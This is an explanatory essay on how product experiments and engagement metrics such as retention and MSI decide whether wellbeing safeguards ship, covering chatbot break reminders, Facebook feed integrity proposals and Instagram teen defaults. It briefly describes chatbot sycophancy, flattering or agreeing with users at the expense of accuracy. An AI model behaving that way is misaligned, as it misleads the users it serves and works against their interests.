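# Judging wellbeing safeguards in consumer chatbots by their effect on engagement metrics

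## How a product test decides whether a safeguard ships

Companies that run consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT change them constantly. Before releasing a change to everybody, they often test it on a sample of live users and measure, among other things, whether those users come back. Some of these changes are wellbeing safeguards, which are features, defaults or model behaviours intended to protect users' mental health, their relationships or their control over their own use. A safeguard may work by getting people to use the product less or by withholding something they enjoy, so an effective one can look like a failure in the test. The company then has to decide whether to release it anyway. Social media companies faced this decision first, and chatbot companies now face it with products that people confide in.

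### From candidate to launch review

Engineers first check a proposed change, such as a new button, a new default setting or a retrained model, offline on stored data or prepared conversations. If it passes, they run an A/B test. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest form, drawing on the authors' work at Microsoft. Software randomly assigns each user to the control group, which keeps the existing product, or the treatment group, which gets the same product with the change added. Seasons, news and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change.

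Teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but base the decision on a handful. The target metric is the number a team has to raise. On a consumer product it is often an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use the product, such as sessions, messages or time spent. Daily active users is the number of people who use a product on a given day. Retention is the share of users who return after a set interval, such as a day or a month. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe retention as measuring the "active choice to use the platform", whereas clicks and watch time measure what people do after arriving. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

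A guardrail metric is a number that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit if it is to ship. Page load time is usually a guardrail metric on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Almost any new feature slows the page a little, and reviewers accept small delays but generally not large ones. Most metrics of either kind are proxies, which the company measures because they are easier to measure than what matters.

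Some companies use a written rule to make the decision. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the one used at the music service Spotify. At least one success metric (Spotify's name for a target metric) must improve by more than chance would explain. For every guardrail metric, the data must rule out a loss bigger than a tolerated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Further tests check whether any metric, including the success metrics, has significantly deteriorated, and whether there are signs that the experiment itself went wrong, such as groups of the wrong size. The rule combines these results into a "shipping recommendation".

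People usually make the final decision about what ships. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how the Chinese games company NetEase does this for its gaming-community app. At a meeting called Launch Review, reviewers weigh the offline evidence, the effects on live users, the business guardrails and the engineering, then decide whether a candidate goes to all users. Most candidates never get that far. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Failure is common among product ideas, so a safeguard's failure in a test is not by itself evidence that the company was indifferent to its users.

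### The safeguards and what can happen to them

Chatbot companies mostly reach for five kinds of safeguard:

- Break reminders interrupt a long session. The one OpenAI announced in August 2025, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), asks whether it is a good time for a break and offers a button to keep chatting. It is a nudge, a prompt or default that steers a choice without removing any option, and it adds a little friction, an extra step or pause that makes an action slightly harder.
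- Less flattering replies counter sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The change is in the model, so users get no button to dismiss it.
- Crisis referrals point a user who mentions suicide or self-harm to a hotline, a professional or someone they trust.
- Limits for minors give teenagers a more restrictive product. They depend on the company knowing who is a teenager.
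- Parental controls let a parent set limits or receive warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, mention alerts that go to parents if a child indicates plans for self-harm.

Suppose a team proposes a break reminder after one hour of continuous chat, and the test shows that fewer users return. The company can ship the reminder as designed, weaken it (say, by waiting three hours), make it a setting that users have to find and switch on, delay it until a later version or another test, or drop it. Unless it drops the reminder, the company can say that the reminder exists or is coming, which is one reason to look at what users actually got, particularly when a safeguard is optional. Cunningham and colleagues report that controls over what a feed shows often have low usage rates, and a wellbeing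 setting that is off by default could easily have the same problem.

### Why the test is lopsided

In a hypothetical test, a company shows the one-hour reminder to 100,000 users and compares them with a control group of 100,000 who don't see it. It records how many users in each group return the next day and how many have conversations that show signs of one rare and serious harm. In the control group, 0.15% of users show these signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates of the same order of magnitude for several kinds of distress. The reminder reduces the number of users who return by 1% and the number who show signs of the harm by 10%.

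Whether either change stands out from chance depends on the standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck alone would produce between two groups getting the same product. For two shares, NIST's *DIFFERENCE OF PROPORTION HYPOTHESIS TEST*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives a formula equivalent to this:

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}, \qquad z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{SE}$$

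Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in the two arms, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of users, and $p$ is the share in both arms combined. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when $z$ is above 1.96 or below $-1.96$.

| | Control | With reminder | Standard error | z | Users per arm for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returned next day | 60% (60,000) | 59.4% (59,400) | 0.22 points | 2.7 | about 105,000 |
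| Showed signs of the harm | 0.15% (150) | 0.135% (135) | 0.017 points | 0.9 | about 1 million |

So the company detects the small relative loss and misses the large relative gain. The reason is easiest to see in the counts. When about 150 people in each group show signs of a harm, the gap between the groups will typically be around 17 by luck alone, and a true gap of 15 disappears into it. The last column concerns power, the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs approximately

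$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

users. With 100,000 per arm, the company has about one chance in seven of detecting the fall in harm. If the harm fell by only 1%, the same relative change as in retention, it would need about 104 million users per arm.

The largest companies could put a million users in each arm of a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, so two arms of that size would include a quarter of one percent of them. A small companion app (a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or role-play) does not have enough users to do this, and a large company will run a smaller test if the team chooses the sample size for the retention metric.

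A larger test still depends on how harms are labeled. Before anyone can count a harm, somebody has to define it and decide which conversations fit the definition. In its process for sensitive conversations, OpenAI maps out the types of harm before measuring them. Even experts disagree about labels. OpenAI found that clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Automatic detection adds false alarms. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that in the hypothetical case half the flagged users are false alarms whom the reminder does not affect. A 10% fall in real cases then appears as a 5% fall in flagged users, and the company needs about 4 million users per arm instead of 1 million.

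Product tests can also be too short to show a safeguard's full effect. Tests that inform a launch typically run for one to two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though some companies keep a holdout group without new features for six to twelve months. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper arguing that chatbots need a mode built for long-term wellbeing, cites families who describe weeks of mounting reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. A two-week test can end before such harm becomes visible. It may also miss a later recovery in engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group.

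In the hypothetical case, 600 fewer users return the next day and 15 fewer show signs of the harm, so 40 fewer users return for each person spared. Whether that is a good trade depends on values, and a larger sample can't settle it. The trade feels different at scale, though, because a drop of 0.015 percentage points among 800 million users means 120,000 fewer people showing signs of the harm.

Under a rule like Spotify's, the reminder would probably not be recommended for shipping. Its natural success metric is the harm it is meant to reduce, and the test will usually fail to detect an improvement there. Whether it passes the retention guardrail depends on the margin, which is the loss the company will tolerate. The reminder fails with a margin of half a point but passes with one and a half points, although the separate test for deterioration would still flag the drop. Setting the margin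 therefore means deciding how much use the company will give up, even if the person setting it sees it as a technical parameter.

The same arithmetic favours changes that do harm. Many experiments are "neutral launches", such as code migrations, which only have to leave the metrics where they were. Most platforms pass them if the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, contains zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, researchers at Meta, object that this confuses absence of evidence with evidence of harmlessness, and that the rule is easiest to pass when data are scarce. Turn the hypothetical case around: a feature that raises the rare harm from 0.135% to 0.15% has a $z$ of 0.9 and passes. (Oddly, scarcity could also help a safeguard. With 20,000 users per arm, the fall in retention would have a $z$ of 1.2 and pass too.)

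Alcain and colleagues propose instead to calculate a change's expected loss, which is the chance that it does damage multiplied by the average size of the damage if it does. For the feature in the example, that is about 81% times 0.021 points, or 0.017 points, which would raise the harm by about 12%. They found that blocking changes with an expected loss above 1% reproduced all 17 recorded decisions of an expert committee, but they were studying engineering changes, so that threshold should not be applied directly to suicide risk. The data on rare harms are so noisy that even two arms with identical counts would show an expected loss of nearly 5%, so a 1% threshold would block almost every change until the team collected more data. That may be the right requirement for a change that could hurt people, but meeting it would take a lot of resources.

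### The case for watching retention, and the case against

Bing adopted return visits as a metric because its earlier metrics could improve when search results got worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave users very poor results during an experiment. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. By the company's headline goals, the bug was a success. The researchers then split the monthly number of queries into three factors: users, sessions per user, and queries per session. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each arm, and queries per session should fall if people find answers quickly. The researchers therefore chose sessions per user as the factor to raise, reasoning that satisfied users come more often.

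OpenAI reasons in much the same way. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI also says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is compatible with wanting people back, because someone can visit briefly and often.

Two further arguments concern safeguards in particular. The first is that a safeguard protects only the people who stay, and a user who finds a chatbot cold or preachy may go to a competitor with fewer protections. The second is that a drop in retention may be the first sign that a safeguard is clumsy. A crisis message that appears whenever a novelist writes about a death, or a reminder that interrupts someone halfway through a tax return, annoys people without protecting them. Anderson and colleagues concede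 that the assistants they propose, which are built around long-term wellbeing, could seem intrusive or moralising and drive users away. They suggest making the wellbeing mode opt-in, which limits the backlash but again raises the question of how many people would switch it on.

However, while satisfied users may well return, returning users are not necessarily satisfied, let alone better off. Someone who opens a companion chatbot every night because they cannot stop adds as much to retention as someone who opens it every night for help with homework. Someone who gets through a bad month, goes back to their friends and stops using the chatbot counts as a loss. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better. Companion chatbot users often have no task to finish, so the reasoning used at Bing is weaker here. People come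 to a search engine with a task, and a failed search gives them a reason to try another search engine.

The argument that users will leave for less protected competitors has some merit, but a retention figure cannot support it, because the figure is the same whether a user left for such an app, rang a friend or went to bed. To use the argument honestly, a company would have to find out where users went and explain why the argument does not apply equally to every safeguard that anybody dislikes.

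There are more direct ways to check whether a safeguard is clumsy. In May 2026 OpenAI added short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations when a serious risk arises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a check on everyday chats, in which users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This kind of check is imperfect too, because people tend to prefer agreeable replies, and a safeguard against flattery could fail simply for making replies less agreeable. But it does examine the ordinary conversations that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone.

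### Veto, input or diagnostic

Much of the disagreement is about how much authority retention should have, and companies give their metrics very different amounts of it.

When a metric has a veto, any change that lowers it beyond the limit is rejected, whatever else the change achieves. NetEase's automated system rejects any candidate that breaches a protected metric, however well it does on the main score. Zhang and colleagues compare this rule to the vetoes in human launch reviews. If retention has a veto, a safeguard that lowers it beyond the limit will not ship, however much it protects users.

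When retention is an input, companies weigh it with other measures. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, explain that Bing weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, such as sessions per user, because revenue alone could lead to a site full of ads. According to *AgentX* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou's system for automated product experiments combines several business objectives into one lifetime-value score, so a bad result on one guardrail metric does not automatically block a change. Severe deterioration still blocks the change, moderate deterioration sends it to human reviewers, and some metrics are only monitored. A change with a large enough benefit can go through as an exception.

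A combined score can be more favorable to safeguards than a veto, provided the score includes their benefits. Preventing a harm adds nothing to the score if the company has not defined that harm or cannot detect it in a two-week test. Reviewers then see a measured loss of retention and no measured benefit, so retention works as a veto even though nobody intended it to. Companies can also check how well their launch rules perform. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past A/B tests to compare rules by their estimated cumulative effect on a "north star" metric, the long-term goal for which the everyday metrics are proxies. Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result. But if the north star does not include wellbeing, a rule can pass this kind of check and still reject good safeguards.

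Dmitriev and colleagues use diagnostic metrics to work out where a movement in the main result came from. These metrics don't determine whether a change ships. A company that used retention in this way would first decide to ship break reminders, on clinical advice for instance, and then look at who stopped returning. If the drop is concentrated among people who had been chatting past two in the morning, the reminder may be working as intended. If it comes from people whom the reminder interrupted in the middle of work, the team should change when the reminder appears.

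## Facebook's news feed and the integrity team's proposals, 2018 to 2021

Outsiders know more about Facebook's launch decisions than about most companies', because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to American regulators and Congress in 2021. Many of the documents concern the news feed, the personalised list of posts people see when they open Facebook. The proposals described here came mostly from the company's integrity teams, the staff who work to reduce harm on the service. These proposals targeted falsehood and hostility more than users' mental health, but they had to satisfy the same engagement metrics as a wellbeing safeguard would.

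### What the feed rewarded

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people, and warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. By his account, the change was a wellbeing safeguard.

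*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the internal documents, reports a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) dates the plan to December 2017. One employee combined both motives in a training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

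The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a weighted count of what people do with a post. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

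To rank a feed by such a metric, software has to predict the interactions before they happen. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predictions, to which platforms add up to hundreds of other terms. In simplified form, the score of post $i$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(u,i)$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$ and $w_k$ is the number of points for that action. Suppose a holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment. It scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a long comment scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, so it ranks higher, even if every comment is an insult.

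In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Facebook researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Publishers and parties depended on Facebook for their audience and had reason to complain, but the company's own data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

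Emoji reactions caused a related problem because Facebook's ranking gave an angry face as much weight as a heart. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research in 2018 linked misinformation and low-quality news to posts that drew many angry reactions, and Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

The change worked as a business decision. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The evidence on user satisfaction is mixed. In repeated surveys that summer, many people felt that their feeds had got worse, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison with a holdout group in which 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction.

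Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. The survey could have detected an average difference of about 0.02 standard deviations if half of the respondents were in the holdout group, or about 0.04 if only 5% were. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, though the survey could have missed benefits or harms to a small group. Facebook had justified the change on wellbeing grounds, but it mostly raised daily use and had no measurable effect on wellbeing.

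### The "bad for the world" experiment

In November 2020 a team of data scientists and engineers at Facebook told colleagues what it had found in several experiments named "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article, describe what they did:

1. Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world".
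2. Staff compared the answers with how widely each post had spread. Posts that many people saw were more likely to get the answer "bad".
3. The team trained a machine-learning model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world.
4. In a first experiment, the feed demoted those posts, meaning that it ranked them lower. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each such visit a session, and executives watched the number closely.
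5. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell.

Facebook approved the weaker version. In its summary, the team called the earlier results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said this had motivated a different approach. Engagement was the stated reason for weakening the safeguard, which is rare in cases of this kind. The summary does not record an executive rejecting the stronger version. The team seems to have redesigned it because of the metric, before anyone had to reject it. Roose and colleagues give no figures for the fall in sessions or the reduction in bad posts, so nobody can judge the trade from their account.

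It is also unclear why sessions fell. People may come back for posts that they themselves consider bad for the world, or the model may have made too many mistakes. At the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its predictions of people's answers to such surveys typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. If Facebook's model was no better, strong demotion would have pushed down many posts that users did not object to, and a more accurate model might have recovered the lost sessions without weaker demotion.

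The strength of a demotion matters most for posts with very high scores. Facebook staff calculated in October 2019 that even a 90% demotion would not hold back some posts, because other parts of the algorithm amplified them hundreds of times, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. A post with a score of 1,000 would still have 100 after such a cut, and would rank above an ordinary post with 50. The weaker version would therefore have had the least effect on some of the most widely seen posts, which were the ones the survey had made people worry about.

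Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may well be true, but engagement could still be one reason among several, and the team's summary was about sessions, not time spent.

### The boost for predicted reshares

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Data scientists later focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI. When the software decided whether to show somebody a post, it counted the interactions it expected from that person and also those it expected further down the chain, if the person passed the post on. In the notation of one internal note, the value of a post was

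$$V = \gamma_1\,(\text{upstream}) + \gamma_2\,(\text{downstream})$$

The integrity team proposed, in effect, setting $\gamma_2$ to zero. Early tests on posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

That April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, presented Zuckerberg with several proposals, including one to extend the change to other content. Hagey and Horwitz quote the memo Stepanov wrote afterwards: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The Journal describes this as Zuckerberg resisting the fix. The memo is a colleague's report of a meeting and doesn't define "material", but it records an explicit condition on launching, which made MSI a guardrail metric.

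This guardrail was especially hard to satisfy because MSI consists largely of comments and reshares. A change that makes posts spread less will usually lower MSI, even if every user comes back just as often and is happier. The guardrail therefore protected the kind of activity that the integrity team thought was causing the trouble, rather than retention as a whole.

The idea also had critics who cared about harm. In screenshots disclosed as Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a departing employee argued in December 2020 that a penalty on everything likely to spread is inefficient, because it also gives up engagement on harmless posts. The profile name is "tomcunningham", so this is apparently the lead author of the workshop paper. The employee preferred to improve predictions of which posts were bad. The employee also believed that Facebook still counted downstream engagement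 in full when it evaluated experiments, so an engineer who found another way to promote the same clickbait would see the metrics rise and could launch the change.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, took the opposite view. It argued that fact-checkers and automated classifiers missed a lot in countries at risk of violence, and that a rule that ignored a post's content could fill the gaps. Such a rule would also be easier to defend, since nobody had to judge individual posts. The planned experiment would run for a month on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, 3% spread across the test conditions and 1% in the control group. It would test three changes, including removing the downstream boost from all content. The team would judge the changes by their effect on misinformation and inflammatory content, but also on "core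 growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

Haugen told Bloomberg that Facebook decided against demoting deep reshares because doing so would have reduced the amount of content on the platform. Osborne replied that the company did use the measure in rare cases, but sparingly, because it affects benign speech as well as misinformation. This objection is reasonable, but it differs from the condition in Stepanov's memo. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

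Engagement does not explain every decision on the April 2020 proposals. TIME reports that staff also showed Zuckerberg a plan to demote pages that built an audience by reposting viral material. These pages accounted for 64% of the misinformation views on pages but only 19% of all page views. Staff predicted no loss of daily visits or likes, but after Zuckerberg's feedback they put the plan aside for projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that initial results had not shown a significant effect and that researchers remained free to continue. Some researchers had noted that the plan might lower MSI, but staff did not record that as the reason for setting it aside. Zuckerberg approved several other suggestions from the same presentation, including demotions based on each user's own feedback.

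### Who could propose and who could block

Facebook set up its integrity teams in 2017 and placed them around the company, according to an earlier Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). The teams' engineers and data scientists could propose changes and test them. But the product managers who ran the feed had meaningful social interactions (MSI) as their goal, so integrity teams often asked them to accept a drop in their own target metric. Integrity staff also had to explain any effect a proposal might have on growth.

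Every significant proposal to change the ranking for integrity reasons needed approval from engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees called this review "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments disagreed, Zuckerberg decided. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the process, defended it as a check on engineers whose politics might influence the platform.

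Many of the objections were about politics. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, had a central role in the reviews when conservatives were accusing Facebook of bias.

| Proposal | Outcome | Objection, according to employees | The company's account | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sparing Sharing": reduce the spread of posts favoured by hyperactive users | Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weight by 80% | It would be unfair to enthusiastic users, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting cookies | Kaplan did not recall the example but worried about publishers with devoted followings | Horwitz and Seetharaman |
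| "Correct the record": tell people they had interacted with false news | Facebook kept it to Covid-19 | It would mostly notify people who shared stories from right-wing sites | The tool was less effective than hoped | Roose and colleagues |
| "Hate bait": demote posts that provoke a flood of hateful comments | Facebook used it on groups but not on pages | It would mainly affect right-wing publishers | It could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and opponents could abuse it | Roose and colleagues |

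Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that Facebook had shelved either of the last two because of politics or reduced usage. The departing employee's notes support the employees' version in general terms. They describe public policy staff commonly vetoing launches that would hurt "politically sensitive actors", and quote a July 2020 internal objection that changing group recommendations could lead to accusations of bias during the election.

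Staff nevertheless considered engagement from the start. In mid-2018 a team working on polarisation described some of its ideas as "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". This forecast suggests that staff expected proposals that would reduce engagement to need a special justification, but it doesn't establish why executives later turned ideas down.

### Facebook's defence

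Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), he argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that the Journal had quoted selectively. His criticism has some merit, because much of the evidence consists of posts by individual employees, and a former integrity worker said in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that Facebook's internal "posting culture" makes them easy to misread. But Stepanov's memo and the "bad for the world" summary concern particular decisions, and Clegg addresses neither.

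Zuckerberg gave a more specific defence in an October 2021 note, reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He pointed out that Facebook had reduced viral video and promoted posts from friends "knowing it would mean people spent less time on Facebook", and suggested that a company that put profit first would not do that.

Facebook (2018) told investors that changes in the last quarter of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily active users. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reports that Zuckerberg put the fall at roughly 5% of all time spent. Daily active users rose from 1.37 to 1.40 billion over the quarter, although Computerworld reports a drop from 185 to 184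 million in the United States and Canada. These totals also reflect everything else that happened that quarter, so they can't isolate the effect of the video change.

The example shows that Facebook did give up some engagement. But it gave up time per visit, and the MSI tests of 2018 then showed daily use mostly improving. A better test of Zuckerberg's argument would be a change that Facebook kept even though people came back less often. In the "bad for the world" case, the team redesigned the change when people came back less often.

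Facebook was more willing to take risks in an emergency. After the 2020 election Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more prominent. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", though nobody knew how it would affect time spent. Rosen said of the emergency changes that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent".

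### Whether quality pays in the long run

Some of these conflicts are a product of short tests if people eventually come back more often to a better feed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop of platform staff and academics who generally believed that people do. The participants thought that adding many kinds of quality signal, such as a penalty for clickbait, significantly increases long-term retention. Haugen had recommended a more chronological feed, but the participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed does. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose.

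Their best evidence from Facebook is the "minimal integrity holdout", a randomly chosen group whose feeds used fewer quality signals. After one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. The same pattern appeared in the YouTube test, where watch time first fell and then recovered. A launch test of one or two weeks would have shown Facebook's quality signals reducing engagement. Even a holdout of six to twelve months might have been too short, because the published figures don't show when the effect reversed.

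Sessions might have recovered in the same way under the stronger "bad for the world" demotion, but nothing in the published account suggests that Facebook ran it long enough to find out. There are reasons to doubt that they would have. The largest effects in the holdout came from the signals against clickbait and ad-heavy pages, which disappoint people as soon as they click, whereas an outrageous post may keep people coming back for years. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers about individual posts correlated with long-term retention, but the authors knew of no clear public evidence that using such models in ranking helps. Retention is also different from wellbeing, which ranking changes typically moved by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

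Later research has not settled the matter. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines whether people reacted less to news after Facebook gave it a lower priority, and whether the change affected untrustworthy and high-quality outlets differently. The researchers also tracked how much publishers posted and how people reacted to other content, to separate the algorithm's effect from other causes. But someone who stops reacting to news may still open Facebook every day, so measuring reactions does not show whether people used Facebook less.

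## Instagram's protections for teenagers

Instagram and Facebook belong to the same company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Instagram's safety staff also had to get their proposals past colleagues responsible for growth, but these proposals were wellbeing safeguards in the strict sense. The staff wanted to protect teenagers from unwanted contact, comparing their popularity with other people's, and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

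Most of the evidence about these proposals comes from lawsuits. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in November by lawyers for six American school districts, argues that the districts' claims against Meta and other companies should go to trial. It consists largely of short quotations from internal documents and sworn testimony, along with the lawyers' interpretation of them. The quotations seem reliable, since the judge repeated several of them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a parallel case that 29 states brought against Meta. The lawyers' interpretation needs more caution, because neither this ruling nor a similar one by the same court for one of the school districts decides whose version is true. The court found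 only that there was enough evidence for a trial.

### Private accounts by default

Anyone can see the posts on a public Instagram account, but only followers the owner has approved can see those on a private one. In autumn 2019, Meta's researchers interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles for an hour each. Almost all of the users thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default and limiting who could tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

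Meta asked its growth team, which works to increase the number of users, to estimate what the company would lose by making the change. One reply was that it would "likely smash engagement". New users with private accounts make fewer connections, so they have less reason to return. The best-known estimate is a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The school districts' brief dates this estimate to spring 2020 and cites deposition testimony for it, not an internal document.

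That April, Meta told its wellbeing researchers that it would not create the new defaults. The researchers then published an internal note supporting the decision. They mentioned growth only in passing and argued mainly that restricting contact with strangers would stop new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. This is a real drawback, because plenty of teenagers go online to find people who share an interest. But the lawyers also quote a request, which they attribute to Meta's leadership, for "a story that frames our decision that we’ve already made", so the note is poor evidence of why Meta decided as it did.

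When the proposal came back in August 2020, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team was opposed, at least for the time being, because it forecast that the number of teenagers using the service each day would be 2.2% lower after five years. Meta followed the growth team's advice over that of the other five and did not launch. In two internal documents, employees gave the effect on engagement as the reason, writing that "the growth impact was too high" and that the proposal was "scrapped due to growth concerns".

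Meta also estimated that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. If this figure and the 1.5 million describe the same version of the default, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions a year for each monthly user it lost. Some of that reduction might have come from teenagers using Instagram less. The lawyers multiply the daily figure by 365 and conclude that a year's delay led to 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". Their initial description of the daily figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't specify that each interaction involved an adult.

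In 2021 Meta launched a narrower version. New users who gave an age under 16 saw a screen offering a public or private account, with "private" preselected. Existing users kept their settings, although Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) mentions notifications encouraging under-16s to switch. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified that the screen was not a "true default setting". According to the lawyers' summary of her testimony, Meta knew that fewer teenagers would end up with private accounts this way and chose the screen because of growth.

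Some employees doubted that the change protected anybody. One complained of "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics" and thought its purpose was to reassure regulators while Meta planned a version of Instagram for children under 13. The change may have shown no benefit partly because the default covered only users registered as under 16. According to another internal document, at least 30 to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults.

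Meta did not make accounts private by default for all teenagers, including existing users, until the end of 2024. It did so as part of Teen Accounts, which also limits who can contact teenagers and what they see. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the limits. Meta reports on its website that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the limits, though that may reflect the permission rule as much as what teenagers want.

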